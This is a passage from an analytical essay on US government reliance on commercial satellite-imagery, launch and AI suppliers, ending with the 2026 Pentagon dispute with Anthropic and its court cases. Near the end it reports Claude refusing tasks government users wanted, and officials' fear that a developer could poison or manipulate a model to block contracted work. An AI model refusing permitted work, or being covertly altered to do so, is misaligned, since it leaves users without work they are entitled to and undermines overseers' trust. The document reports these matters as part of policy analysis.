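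The agency then began committing money in advance so that companies could build better satellites. Under a programme called NextView, it awarded DigitalGlobe a contract worth about $500 million in 2003 and gave Orbimage a similar one in 2004. Space Imaging, which had sold the pictures of Afghanistan, won neither contract. Orbimage bought it in early 2006 for roughly $58 million, and the combined company became GeoEye.

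In 2010 the mapping agency, by then called the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, signed ten-year contracts with both surviving companies under a programme called EnhancedView. GeoEye's was worth up to $3.8 billion and DigitalGlobe's about $3.5 billion. The government could decide each year whether to continue, and in 2012 the administration tried to cut the programme's budget roughly in half. The agency renewed DigitalGlobe's service for a full year but offered GeoEye only a few months, and it stopped contributing to GeoEye's next satellite. That July the two companies agreed to merge. DigitalGlobe completed the purchase on 31 January 2013, put GeoEye's next satellite into storage and did not launch it until 2016.

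The mapping agency saved money but was left with a single American supplier of the sharpest images, whereas the Air Force had paid extra in the 1980s to keep a second maker of fighter engines. Relying on one supplier does not seem to have raised the price much. A later contract with DigitalGlobe paid about $300 million a year, the same as the company had been receiving under EnhancedView. DigitalGlobe earned more than half its revenue from the US government, so it could not easily give up the government's business either.

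Competition returned when private investors paid for fleets of small, cheap satellites. In May 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites and had taken over buying commercial images, signed contracts of up to ten years with three companies. Maxar, DigitalGlobe's successor, could earn up to $3.2 billion and BlackSky up to $1 billion. The third contract went to Planet Labs. The suppliers are only partial substitutes. Planet photographs most of the world's land every day, but its daily images are much less sharp than Maxar's.

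### Ukraine's five days without access

Foreign governments can buy images from these companies directly or use images that the US government has bought. Ukraine used an American programme, Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery, which gives approved users access to commercial images collected for the US government. In early March 2025, Ukrainian users received notices that their accounts had been blocked "due to an administrative request", according to Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025).

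Maxar confirmed the suspension on 7 March and said the US government had made the decision. The mapping agency said it was following the administration's directive on support to Ukraine. Washington had also stopped sharing intelligence, which increased the pressure on President Volodymyr Zelensky. Haftko (2025), in *Maxar restores access to commercial satellite imagery for Ukraine*, dates the return of access to 12 March. American and Ukrainian negotiators had met in Jeddah the day before.

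The US government didn't need shutter control to close the accounts, because it was paying for the service. Maxar told Arab News that its programmes for other customers had not changed. In principle Ukraine could still have bought pictures directly, and American licences require companies to offer pictures of a country's territory to its government on reasonable terms, unless the law or the licence forbids it. Ukraine also had a source outside the United States, since a Ukrainian charity had paid in 2022 for the use of a radar satellite run by the Finnish company Iceye. But Ukraine could not have replaced a large supply of pictures in five days while at war. The harm to Ukraine is hard to estimate, because it lost other American intelligence at the same time.

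Free access therefore left Ukraine in a weaker position than a paying customer, because it had no contract with Maxar to enforce and brought the company no revenue through the programme. Foreign users of American AI models lost access in June 2026 through an export directive instead.

### Pictures of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war spread to the Gulf states. Commercial satellite images quickly became important to reporters. On 2 March, CNN published one showing an operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the strike, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026).

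Planet first delayed new pictures of the region by four days, then extended the delay to two weeks on 9 March. A spokesperson said that no government had required this and that "It is Planet's decision" (The Spokesman-Review, *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*). On 4 April the company began withholding pictures indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March. It told customers that the US government had asked all imagery companies to do so (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Vantor, as Maxar's imagery business is now called, said that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own wartime controls.

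The government thus got much of the effect of shutter control by asking. It may not have had the legal power to order a halt, since the 2020 rule exempts satellites with foreign equivalents and both companies have foreign competitors. But a request from an industry's largest customer is hard to refuse, a point that Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) attributes to Ollie Ballinger, an analyst who works with public satellite pictures. Newspapers would also find a company's voluntary decision much harder to challenge in court than a government order.

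American officials suspected that Iran was using commercial satellite pictures to choose targets. Withholding them probably hindered reporters more than it hindered Iran. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence* (Villanueva, 2026) cites reports that the Chinese company MizarVision published pictures of American military assets in the region.

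In May the *Washington Post* nevertheless documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. The newspaper's reporters worked from 128 satellite pictures published by Iranian media and checked 109 of them against pictures from a European civil programme (Kelevitch 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). Early in the war, commercial pictures had already shown more damage to American bases than the administration had acknowledged. The government therefore had a political as well as a military reason to welcome the restrictions, whatever its actual motive. Planet had restored only part of its Middle East coverage by November.

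American forces had to adapt to commercial satellite imagery, as NOAA had expected in 2020. The head of the US Space Force said in April that the imagery was changing how the military must think about operations, according to Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026).

The Gulf states tried to reduce their dependence on American satellite images. The United Arab Emirates is furthest ahead and controls five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres. However, it built them with Iceye, a Finnish company, and Finland is subject to the European Union's export-control regime, which by mid-July had already delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a formal American protest. Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement with Turkey and Pakistan, which both have imaging satellites, but Pakistan relies on Chinese rockets to launch its own. Kelevitch concludes that the region has "change[d] creditors",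 meaning that it has replaced one dependence with another. This may be too harsh on the Emirates, because no foreign government can switch off satellites already in orbit under Emirati control, although one could delay parts or technical help for the next ones.

### Entrenchment, dependence and bargaining power in imagery

Licensing did little to entrench the leading imagery companies. NOAA issued well over 100 licences between 2006 and 2020, and its strictest conditions now apply to the operator with the most advanced satellite. Government contracts did much more to entrench the leading companies. Each round of awards or cuts left one fewer company, and newcomers won comparable contracts only nine years after the last merger, when they had already used private money to put satellites in orbit. A large government contract would also give an AI company an advantage over newcomers, but a smaller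 one, because private demand can support several AI developers.

The United States depends less on any one company than its allies do, because it has its own spy satellites. Maxar had no part in the decision to cut off Ukraine's access, which was made in Washington. An ally in that position gains little by switching to another American supplier, which the same government can also pressure. It needs a supplier in another country, preferably one whose government is willing to resist American pressure.

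The US government has gained bargaining power over American satellite companies, mainly as a customer. It could gain more from a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government, which the House Intelligence Committee has requested from the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence. But it has less control over the images than it used to, because it can no longer buy them all up or stop every seller from releasing them. A restriction on an AI model would likewise become less effective once someone outside American control offered a comparable model. It would be harder to tell when this had happened than it is with images, because two models can score alike on most tests and still differ in the one ability that worries the government.

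## Rocket launch and Starlink

From 2006 to 2015, the US government could buy launches for its large military and spy satellites from only one company, United Launch Alliance (ULA). SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, then broke the monopoly and won most of the work. The government now pays less for a launch, but it depends on a supplier that earns most of its money elsewhere. SpaceX also runs Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's army uses, and has owned a frontier AI developer since February 2026.

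### The merger that created United Launch Alliance

In 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin, the only American companies able to launch the government's heavier satellites, proposed to merge their rocket businesses. Federal law and security policy prevented the government from buying these launches abroad. Moiseyev (2006), an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, warned the Pentagon that the merger would create a lasting monopoly with higher prices and less innovation. He doubted that a newcomer could change this soon, because designing a rocket took many years and more than a billion dollars. The government would also trust only companies with a record of successful launches, because each satellite cost about $1 billion and took five years to build. He named SpaceX as one company that might try to enter the market.

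The two companies already hardly competed. US policy required two separate families of rockets, so that a fault in one would not stop all launches. To keep both in production, the Pentagon planned to divide the launches between the companies without competition and pay them nearly $550 million a year for their infrastructure. The companies said that merging would save about $150 million a year. Moiseyev answered that a monopolist would have little reason to pass the savings on. He also pointed out that the planned arrangement would end in 2011, when the Pentagon could hold a competition if it still had two companies to choose from.

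The Pentagon wanted the merger anyway, arguing that a single workforce launching more often would make the rockets more reliable. In October 2006 the FTC deferred to this judgement and allowed the merger under an order that did not try to restore competition in launch. The order did protect newcomers by requiring Boeing and Lockheed Martin to consider every launch company equally when they bid to deliver satellites to the government in orbit, so they could not shut out a rival to protect ULA.

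ULA's rockets proved very reliable, but by 2012 their cost had risen enough to trigger a law that makes the Pentagon justify a programme to Congress or cancel it. Besides the monopoly, another cause was that Boeing and Lockheed Martin had built their rockets in the 1990s expecting many commercial orders that never came, which left the government to cover most of the fixed costs. In December 2013 the Air Force nevertheless committed to buying 36 rocket cores, the main stages, from ULA without competition.

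### How SpaceX got in

As a newcomer, SpaceX needed a launch record to win military work, and it built that record with customers outside the Pentagon. NASA paid part of the cost of developing the Falcon 9 rocket and the Dragon spacecraft, and in 2008 it awarded SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. Commercial satellite operators also bought launches. Falcon 9 first flew in 2010.

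The Air Force published a guide to certification for new launch companies in 2011, so SpaceX knew broadly what it would have to prove. The two agreed on a detailed plan that included three successful flights of the same version of the rocket. Via Satellite's *US Air Force Certifies Falcon 9 for National Security Launches* (2015) lists 125 criteria, 700 audits and more than 2,800 tasks. The work took two years and cost the Air Force more than $60 million. They amended the agreement during that time, which the Air Force said would let it certify SpaceX when the company was ready. Certification came in May 2015 and ended ULA's monopoly, as Shalal (2015) reported in *U.S. Air Force certifies SpaceX for national security launches*.

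In April 2014 SpaceX sued in the US Court of Federal Claims, arguing that the Air Force should have opened some of the 36-core order to competition. It dropped the case in January 2015, after the Air Force agreed to let companies compete for more launches. The lawsuit put pressure on the Air Force, but no judge ruled on the main complaint and ULA kept its order. SpaceX also lobbied Congress hard, according to socalTECH's *SpaceX Gets Air Force Certification* (2015). Russia's seizure of Crimea in early 2014 helped SpaceX too, because one of ULA's two main rockets used a Russian engine, which became hard to defend in Washington.

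SpaceX won the first open competition, to launch a GPS satellite, in 2016 with a price of about $83 million, and ULA did not bid. Air Force officials said the price was some 40% below their estimate. The drop in commercial prices was larger. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for investors, cites NASA figures of about $2,700 per kilogram for the first Falcon 9, against a historical average of $18,500. Military launches cost more than commercial ones because the government asks for extra testing and services.

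### What an AI entrant would have

Private investors could support a new AI developer as NASA supported SpaceX, but the developer would need far more money than SpaceX did. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, and it spent another $12.7 billion on data centres and other capital. Commercial revenue should be easier to find than it was in rocketry, since a newcomer can sell a good model to the public within weeks of finishing it, as long as no government delays the release.

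A new AI company could also sue over a federal contract, as SpaceX did. It would have a weaker case if the government had only tested a rival's model early or named the rival a trusted partner, because neither requires a contract.

Of SpaceX's advantages, the certification process is the hardest to reproduce in AI. A newcomer can work through the US government's published security requirements for cloud services, but the threshold for advanced cyber capability in Executive Order 14409 is classified, so a company cannot prepare to be tested against it. The Air Force also wanted a second supplier enough to spend its own money and staff on certifying SpaceX. Even with that help, certification took two years, which was tolerable for a rocket that would fly for well over a decade. A newcomer's AI model would be out of date before a process that long was finished.

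### SpaceX becomes the main supplier

In 2020 the Pentagon chose ULA and SpaceX for more than 30 heavy launches, as Strout (2020) reported in *SpaceX and ULA win massive national security launch contracts*. ULA received about 60% of them and SpaceX 40%. The next round, in April 2025, put SpaceX ahead of ULA and added Blue Origin, the rocket company of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. The expected contract values below come from the U.S. Space Force's *Space Systems Command awards National Security Space Launch Phase 3 Lane 2* (2025), and the mission counts come from Astronomy's *SpaceX, Blue Origin, ULA win Space Force contracts worth up to $13.7B* (2025).

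| Company | Missions | Expected value | Average per mission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | 28 | $5.9 billion | $212 million |
| ULA | 19 | $5.4 billion | $282 million |
| Blue Origin | 7 | $2.4 billion | $341 million |

The averages are only a rough guide to prices, because some satellites are heavier or go to more distant orbits. The first orders showed a similar gap. Space Systems Command (2025), which buys launches for the Space Force, gave SpaceX seven missions for $845.8 million (about $121 million each) and ULA two missions for $427.6 million (about $214 million each). The Pentagon was apparently willing to pay more to keep other suppliers in business, as the Air Force had done with fighter engines in the 1980s.

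The Air Force's second engine worked, but in launch the alternatives to SpaceX have mostly been unavailable. SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions in 2025. ULA's new rocket, Vulcan, stopped flying in 2026 after problems with its boosters, and the Space Force moved six missions to SpaceX (SatNews, *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding*, 2026). Blue Origin's New Glenn exploded in May on the company's only launchpad in Florida and will probably not fly again until 2027.

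SpaceX is phasing out Falcon 9 in favour of Starship, a much larger rocket that many military satellites don't fit. According to a Politico report summarised in Boggioni's *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (2026), the Space Force recently tried to book launches for three future missions, but SpaceX declined and no other company offered to take them. Two of the missions belong to a planned network of hundreds of military satellites. A senior Space Force official played down the problem, while a former one said the service was "freaking out a little bit". Three smaller American companies are developing new rockets but have not yet flown them successfully, according to InternetUA's *SpaceX може залишити Пентагон без ракет для запуску супутників* (2026), another summary of the Politico report.

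SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that it might put its own payloads ahead of additional government contracts, partly because it wants to build data centres in orbit. The warning doesn't cover launches SpaceX has already agreed to provide. ULA could hardly have given the same warning, because it had few other customers. The Pentagon is in a similarly weak position to an ordinary buyer whose best supplier has something more profitable to do.

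### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service, which runs on about 9,600 satellites and had 10.3 million subscribers by March 2026. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, SpaceX sent terminals to Ukraine within days of a request from a Ukrainian minister. Russian attacks had damaged other networks, and Ukrainian units soon used Starlink to coordinate artillery, fly drones and talk to headquarters. SpaceX paid some of the cost, and Western governments and private donors paid much of the rest.

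In 2022 SpaceX decided where Starlink would work in the Ukraine war zone, and accounts of two of its decisions conflict. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that the coverage had never been on and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it. Musk gave the same version and said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered coverage cut during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kherson region in late September 2022, which left troops without communications. SpaceX called that report inaccurate.

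The disagreement matters more for judging Musk than for judging Ukraine's position. Even by Musk's own account of Crimea, a private individual decided whether a country at war could carry out an attack, and Ukraine had no contract entitling it to the service it needed. In Hart's example, the mine could at least be sued over the terms it had agreed to.

In September 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not keep paying for Starlink in Ukraine indefinitely, and asked it to take over the funding. Musk publicly reversed this in October, after the request leaked, but in June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract with SpaceX to supply Starlink to Ukraine. It did not publish the terms. The contract made the US government the customer, which reduced the risk that SpaceX would withdraw the service on its own and increased Ukraine's dependence on Washington.

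SpaceX also built Starshield, a separate, more secure network for the US government, and has adapted its satellites for tasks such as tracking targets and warning of missiles. The Pentagon funds Starshield and SpaceX operates it, according to PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine's battlefield operations* (2026). Ukraine gets access through a military package on its Starlink terminals. Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that who decides about coverage is still unsettled, even though the government pays for and controls the service.

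In mid-October 2026, during tension between Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky, Starshield partly stopped working for Ukraine (ABC News, *Ukraine faces loss of key US-affiliated satellite support*, 2026). Connections dropped when a drone flew faster than 161 kilometres an hour, while Russia's newest jet drones can reach 600. A Ukrainian official claimed that every mission using the service was failing by the third day of the speed cap (Katola, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*, 2026). Senior Ukrainian officials saw the disruption as pressure during peace talks. SpaceX said "There has been no change", and the Pentagon gave no explanation.

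The military effect looks smaller than the official's claim suggests. The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine's jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026) reports a think tank's estimate that Ukraine's interception rate for jet drones fell from 77% to about 74%. The official's claim and the estimate could both be right, since the estimate also counts interceptions that did not rely on Starshield. But the estimate covers only the first ten days or so, and in mid-November Zelensky was still saying that the restrictions hindered Ukraine's defence against drones.

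By early December nobody had publicly accepted responsibility. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Kyiv said SpaceX had cited a technical issue, Musk said he had restricted only Starlink, and NATO could not tell who had imposed the cap. When Ukraine lost access to satellite images in March 2025, Maxar confirmed within days that Washington had made the decision, so Ukraine at least knew whom to negotiate with. If an ally got an AI model through a US government contract and the model suddenly refused certain requests, the ally might not know whether the company or the government had changed it.

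Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reports that Musk's unpredictability had led other countries to look for alternatives to SpaceX's satellites. SpaceX tells investors that customers may hesitate to rely on its satellite services if they think politics could interrupt service.

### The Dragon threat of June 2025

Musk advised President Trump in the first months of 2025, and in June the two quarrelled publicly over a budget bill. On 5 June Trump suggested on social media that cancelling Musk's government contracts would be an easy way to save money, as Tesla North recounts in *Trump Wanted to Cut SpaceX Contracts, But Most Were Too 'Vital'* (2025). Musk replied the same day that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat a few hours later,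 after a user on X advised him to cool off.

The White House told the Defense Department and NASA to collect details of SpaceX's contracts, worth about $22 billion, so that it could retaliate if it chose to, four people told Reuters. On 9 June an official at the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, asked agencies to list each contract's value and say whether a competitor could do the work. Officials concluded that most of the contracts were too important to cut, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Investing.com's *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025). The report relied on unnamed sources, but SpaceX's share of military launches has since grown, which is consistent with it.

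The government was in effect checking what alternatives it had to SpaceX, and it found very few. SpaceX had no good alternative to the government either. US agencies provided about a fifth of its 2025 revenue, or roughly a quarter excluding the AI and social media businesses it bought later. Losing that income would have hurt SpaceX badly, though it would have survived. Without SpaceX, NASA would have had to rely on Russia to carry its astronauts. Carrying out either threat would therefore have hurt the side that made it, and neither side visibly gained from making one. But because the threats were made in anger, they were harder to dismiss than if they had been made in a negotiation.

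### One owner for rockets, satellites and AI

SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, on 2 February 2026. xAI had bought X in March 2025, and Musk already controlled all three companies. The deal valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). xAI already had a Pentagon contract, so the company that launches most American military satellites and runs Starshield now also sells the military AI models. Semafor reported that Musk was due to control 85% of the votes after SpaceX listed its shares.

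Owning all three businesses could give SpaceX more leverage in a dispute over any one of them. Grok alone would be fairly easy for the Pentagon to replace, because several other companies sell comparable models. But an official who wanted to drop it or impose terms that Musk disliked would have to consider how he might respond in launch or communications, where the government has few alternatives. There is no public evidence that SpaceX has linked the businesses in this way. The possibility is still worth taking seriously, because Musk threatened to withdraw the Dragon spacecraft during a quarrel that had started over a budget.

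Governments can also exploit links between companies. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country over alleged offences by X, which SpaceX did not then own. SpaceX warns investors that other states may do the same. A larger company has more licences to lose and more regulators to satisfy, which may offset some of what it gains as a supplier.

In May 2026 SpaceX also agreed to rent computing capacity, including about 325,000 Nvidia chips, to Anthropic, a competing AI developer, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. At the full rate, that is $15 billion a year, about four times what US agencies paid SpaceX in 2025. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Musk could therefore take away a large part of a rival's computing power fairly quickly, though SpaceX would lose one of its biggest sources of income. If the deal lasts,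 the US government will matter less to SpaceX as a customer than it did when Musk and Trump quarrelled.

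## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, three days to drop two limits on how the military could use them. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from defence systems. Eight months earlier, officials had looked for SpaceX contracts to cut but found most of them too important. Claude was easier to give up because other companies sold comparable models, but removing it still took months.

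### How Claude reached classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024 through other companies' products, mainly those of Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software already ran on classified networks. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude inside that software, on servers run by Amazon. From March 2025 agencies could also use Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security work, also through partners' platforms. These contractors had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so its limits on military use applied when the Pentagon used Claude through their products.

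In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's agreement was to run for two years. The company had a head start on classified work, having obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

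Anthropic had little practical control over how the military used Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists as undisputed that Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have had to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers would have tested before using. Anthropic therefore relied on the department's promise to follow its usage policy and had no technical means of enforcing it.

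### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

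Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he objected that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be very grave.

Michael, who negotiated for the department, worried about how the limits would work in practice. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He took this to mean that Anthropic claimed the right to approve military operations. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei assured the department that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that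 Anthropic had tried to stop it.

The dispute is a clear example of the gap Hart described in contracts, where someone must decide whatever the text leaves open. "All lawful uses" leaves every unlisted use to the Pentagon. Anthropic's version did the same except for its two prohibitions, which needed interpreting. Officials could argue at length about when the analysis of bulk data becomes mass surveillance, or whether a weapon is autonomous if a soldier is watching a screen. A short list of exceptions can therefore give a supplier a say in more decisions than its length suggests, which is probably what alarmed the Pentagon about the telephone call.

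### The deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the department had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply it, to get Claude without the restrictions.

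Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. They were more consistent as bargaining moves, because a designation would penalize the company for refusing and the Defense Production Act would make refusal impossible.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day at 3:47 pm, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

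The formal determination followed on 3 March. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The determination rested mainly on a four-page memorandum from the day before, in which Michael called Anthropic's conduct an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

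### The terms that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and published part of the contract. The contract let the department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI added a commitment that the system would not intentionally be used for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it would keep its own safety layer, the software that filters what a model will do. Amodei called this "safety theater" in a memo to staff that leaked to the press.

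The two companies' limits look alike on paper but differ in who can change them. OpenAI's limit on weapons applies where law or department policy already requires human control, so the Pentagon can change it by rewriting its policy. Changing Anthropic's limit would have required Anthropic's agreement. OpenAI's commitment on surveillance is closer to what Anthropic wanted, although the word "intentionally" means it does not rule out the accidental collection that Amodei had warned about.

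In May 2026 the department announced agreements with at least seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), to put AI on its classified networks. These companies too agreed to lawful use as the general standard.

### Two laws and two courts

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. Challenges under one law start in a federal trial court, while challenges under the other go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

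| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Passed in 2010 to protect military systems from tampering | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
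| First ruling | 26 March: measures suspended | 8 April: measures left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Early December 2026 | Designation struck down | Designation in force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Lin's injunction of 26 March suspended the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's supply of AI during a war. Together, the rulings kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it serve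 other agencies. Defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it for other work, according to MeriTalk.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, that it had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand, and that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a risk. The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model during an operation, and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin also faulted the procedure. Department rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating with the company. His memorandum gave Anthropic's behaviour towards the press as one reason the risk had grown. Lin rejected the separate claim that Trump had exceeded his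 constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

On 3 September Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its contractors (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). He was right about Pentagon work, because the designation under the 2018 law remained in force. But Lin had struck down Hegseth's wider order, so contractors could do unrelated business with Anthropic.

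The D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He and Judge Neomi Rao also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. They found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

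The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. The 2018 law does not require an adversary, but the other statute does, and an American company that openly insists on contract terms is hard to describe as one. The courts also read the government's motive differently. The Pentagon had demanded the "all lawful uses" term before the quarrel became public and had applied it to every AI supplier, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view of why it stopped buying from Anthropic. But Lin's account of retaliation better explains why Hegseth tried to forbid contractors to buy anything from the company.

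The D.C. Circuit also relied on several occasions when Claude had refused tasks that government users wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The best-documented refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident is some evidence that built-in restrictions can get in the way of legitimate work, but weak evidence that Anthropic would secretly plant them in a military model.

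Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for using a dictionary to interpret key parts of the statute when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, since it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

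### Replacing Claude

Trump wrote on 27 February that the government did not need Anthropic's technology. In the same post, he gave the Pentagon six months to stop using it and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September. The removal was about two-thirds complete in June, roughly halfway through that period.

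Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked Claude the day Trump posted his order, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. An office worker who used Claude to summarise documents could switch to another company's tool the next morning. Michael said that integrating a model into classified systems takes far more work than putting software on a public cloud. Contractors also had to rebuild products that contained Claude to keep selling them to the Pentagon.

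The Pentagon could manage the changeover partly because the models already on its networks kept working. Anthropic could not switch them off, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The company therefore had little power to use the department's dependence to extract concessions during those months. It would have had more at the next upgrade, when the department would have needed a new model.

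The number of frontier developers whose models the Pentagon could use on classified networks rose from one to at least three, and the department did not have to finance the newcomers' models. However, competition did not extend much to smaller developers. OpenAI, Google and xAI had all received the same $200 million agreements as Anthropic in 2025.

In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were deploying Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cited. Anthropic was offering Mythos to selected users through its Project Glasswing. Amodei met senior White House officials that month to discuss working together on the model. The injunction allowed civilian agencies to return to Claude, though Lin's order does not show how many did.

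### What Anthropic stood to lose

The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, less than 1% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue that the company reported in February 2026. The full $200 million would pay for about five days of the computing capacity that Anthropic agreed in May to rent from SpaceX.

The designation put far more of Anthropic's revenue at risk than the agreement was worth, because it also affected the company's other customers. Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the government's measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would have been a seventh of the February figure. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One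 partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

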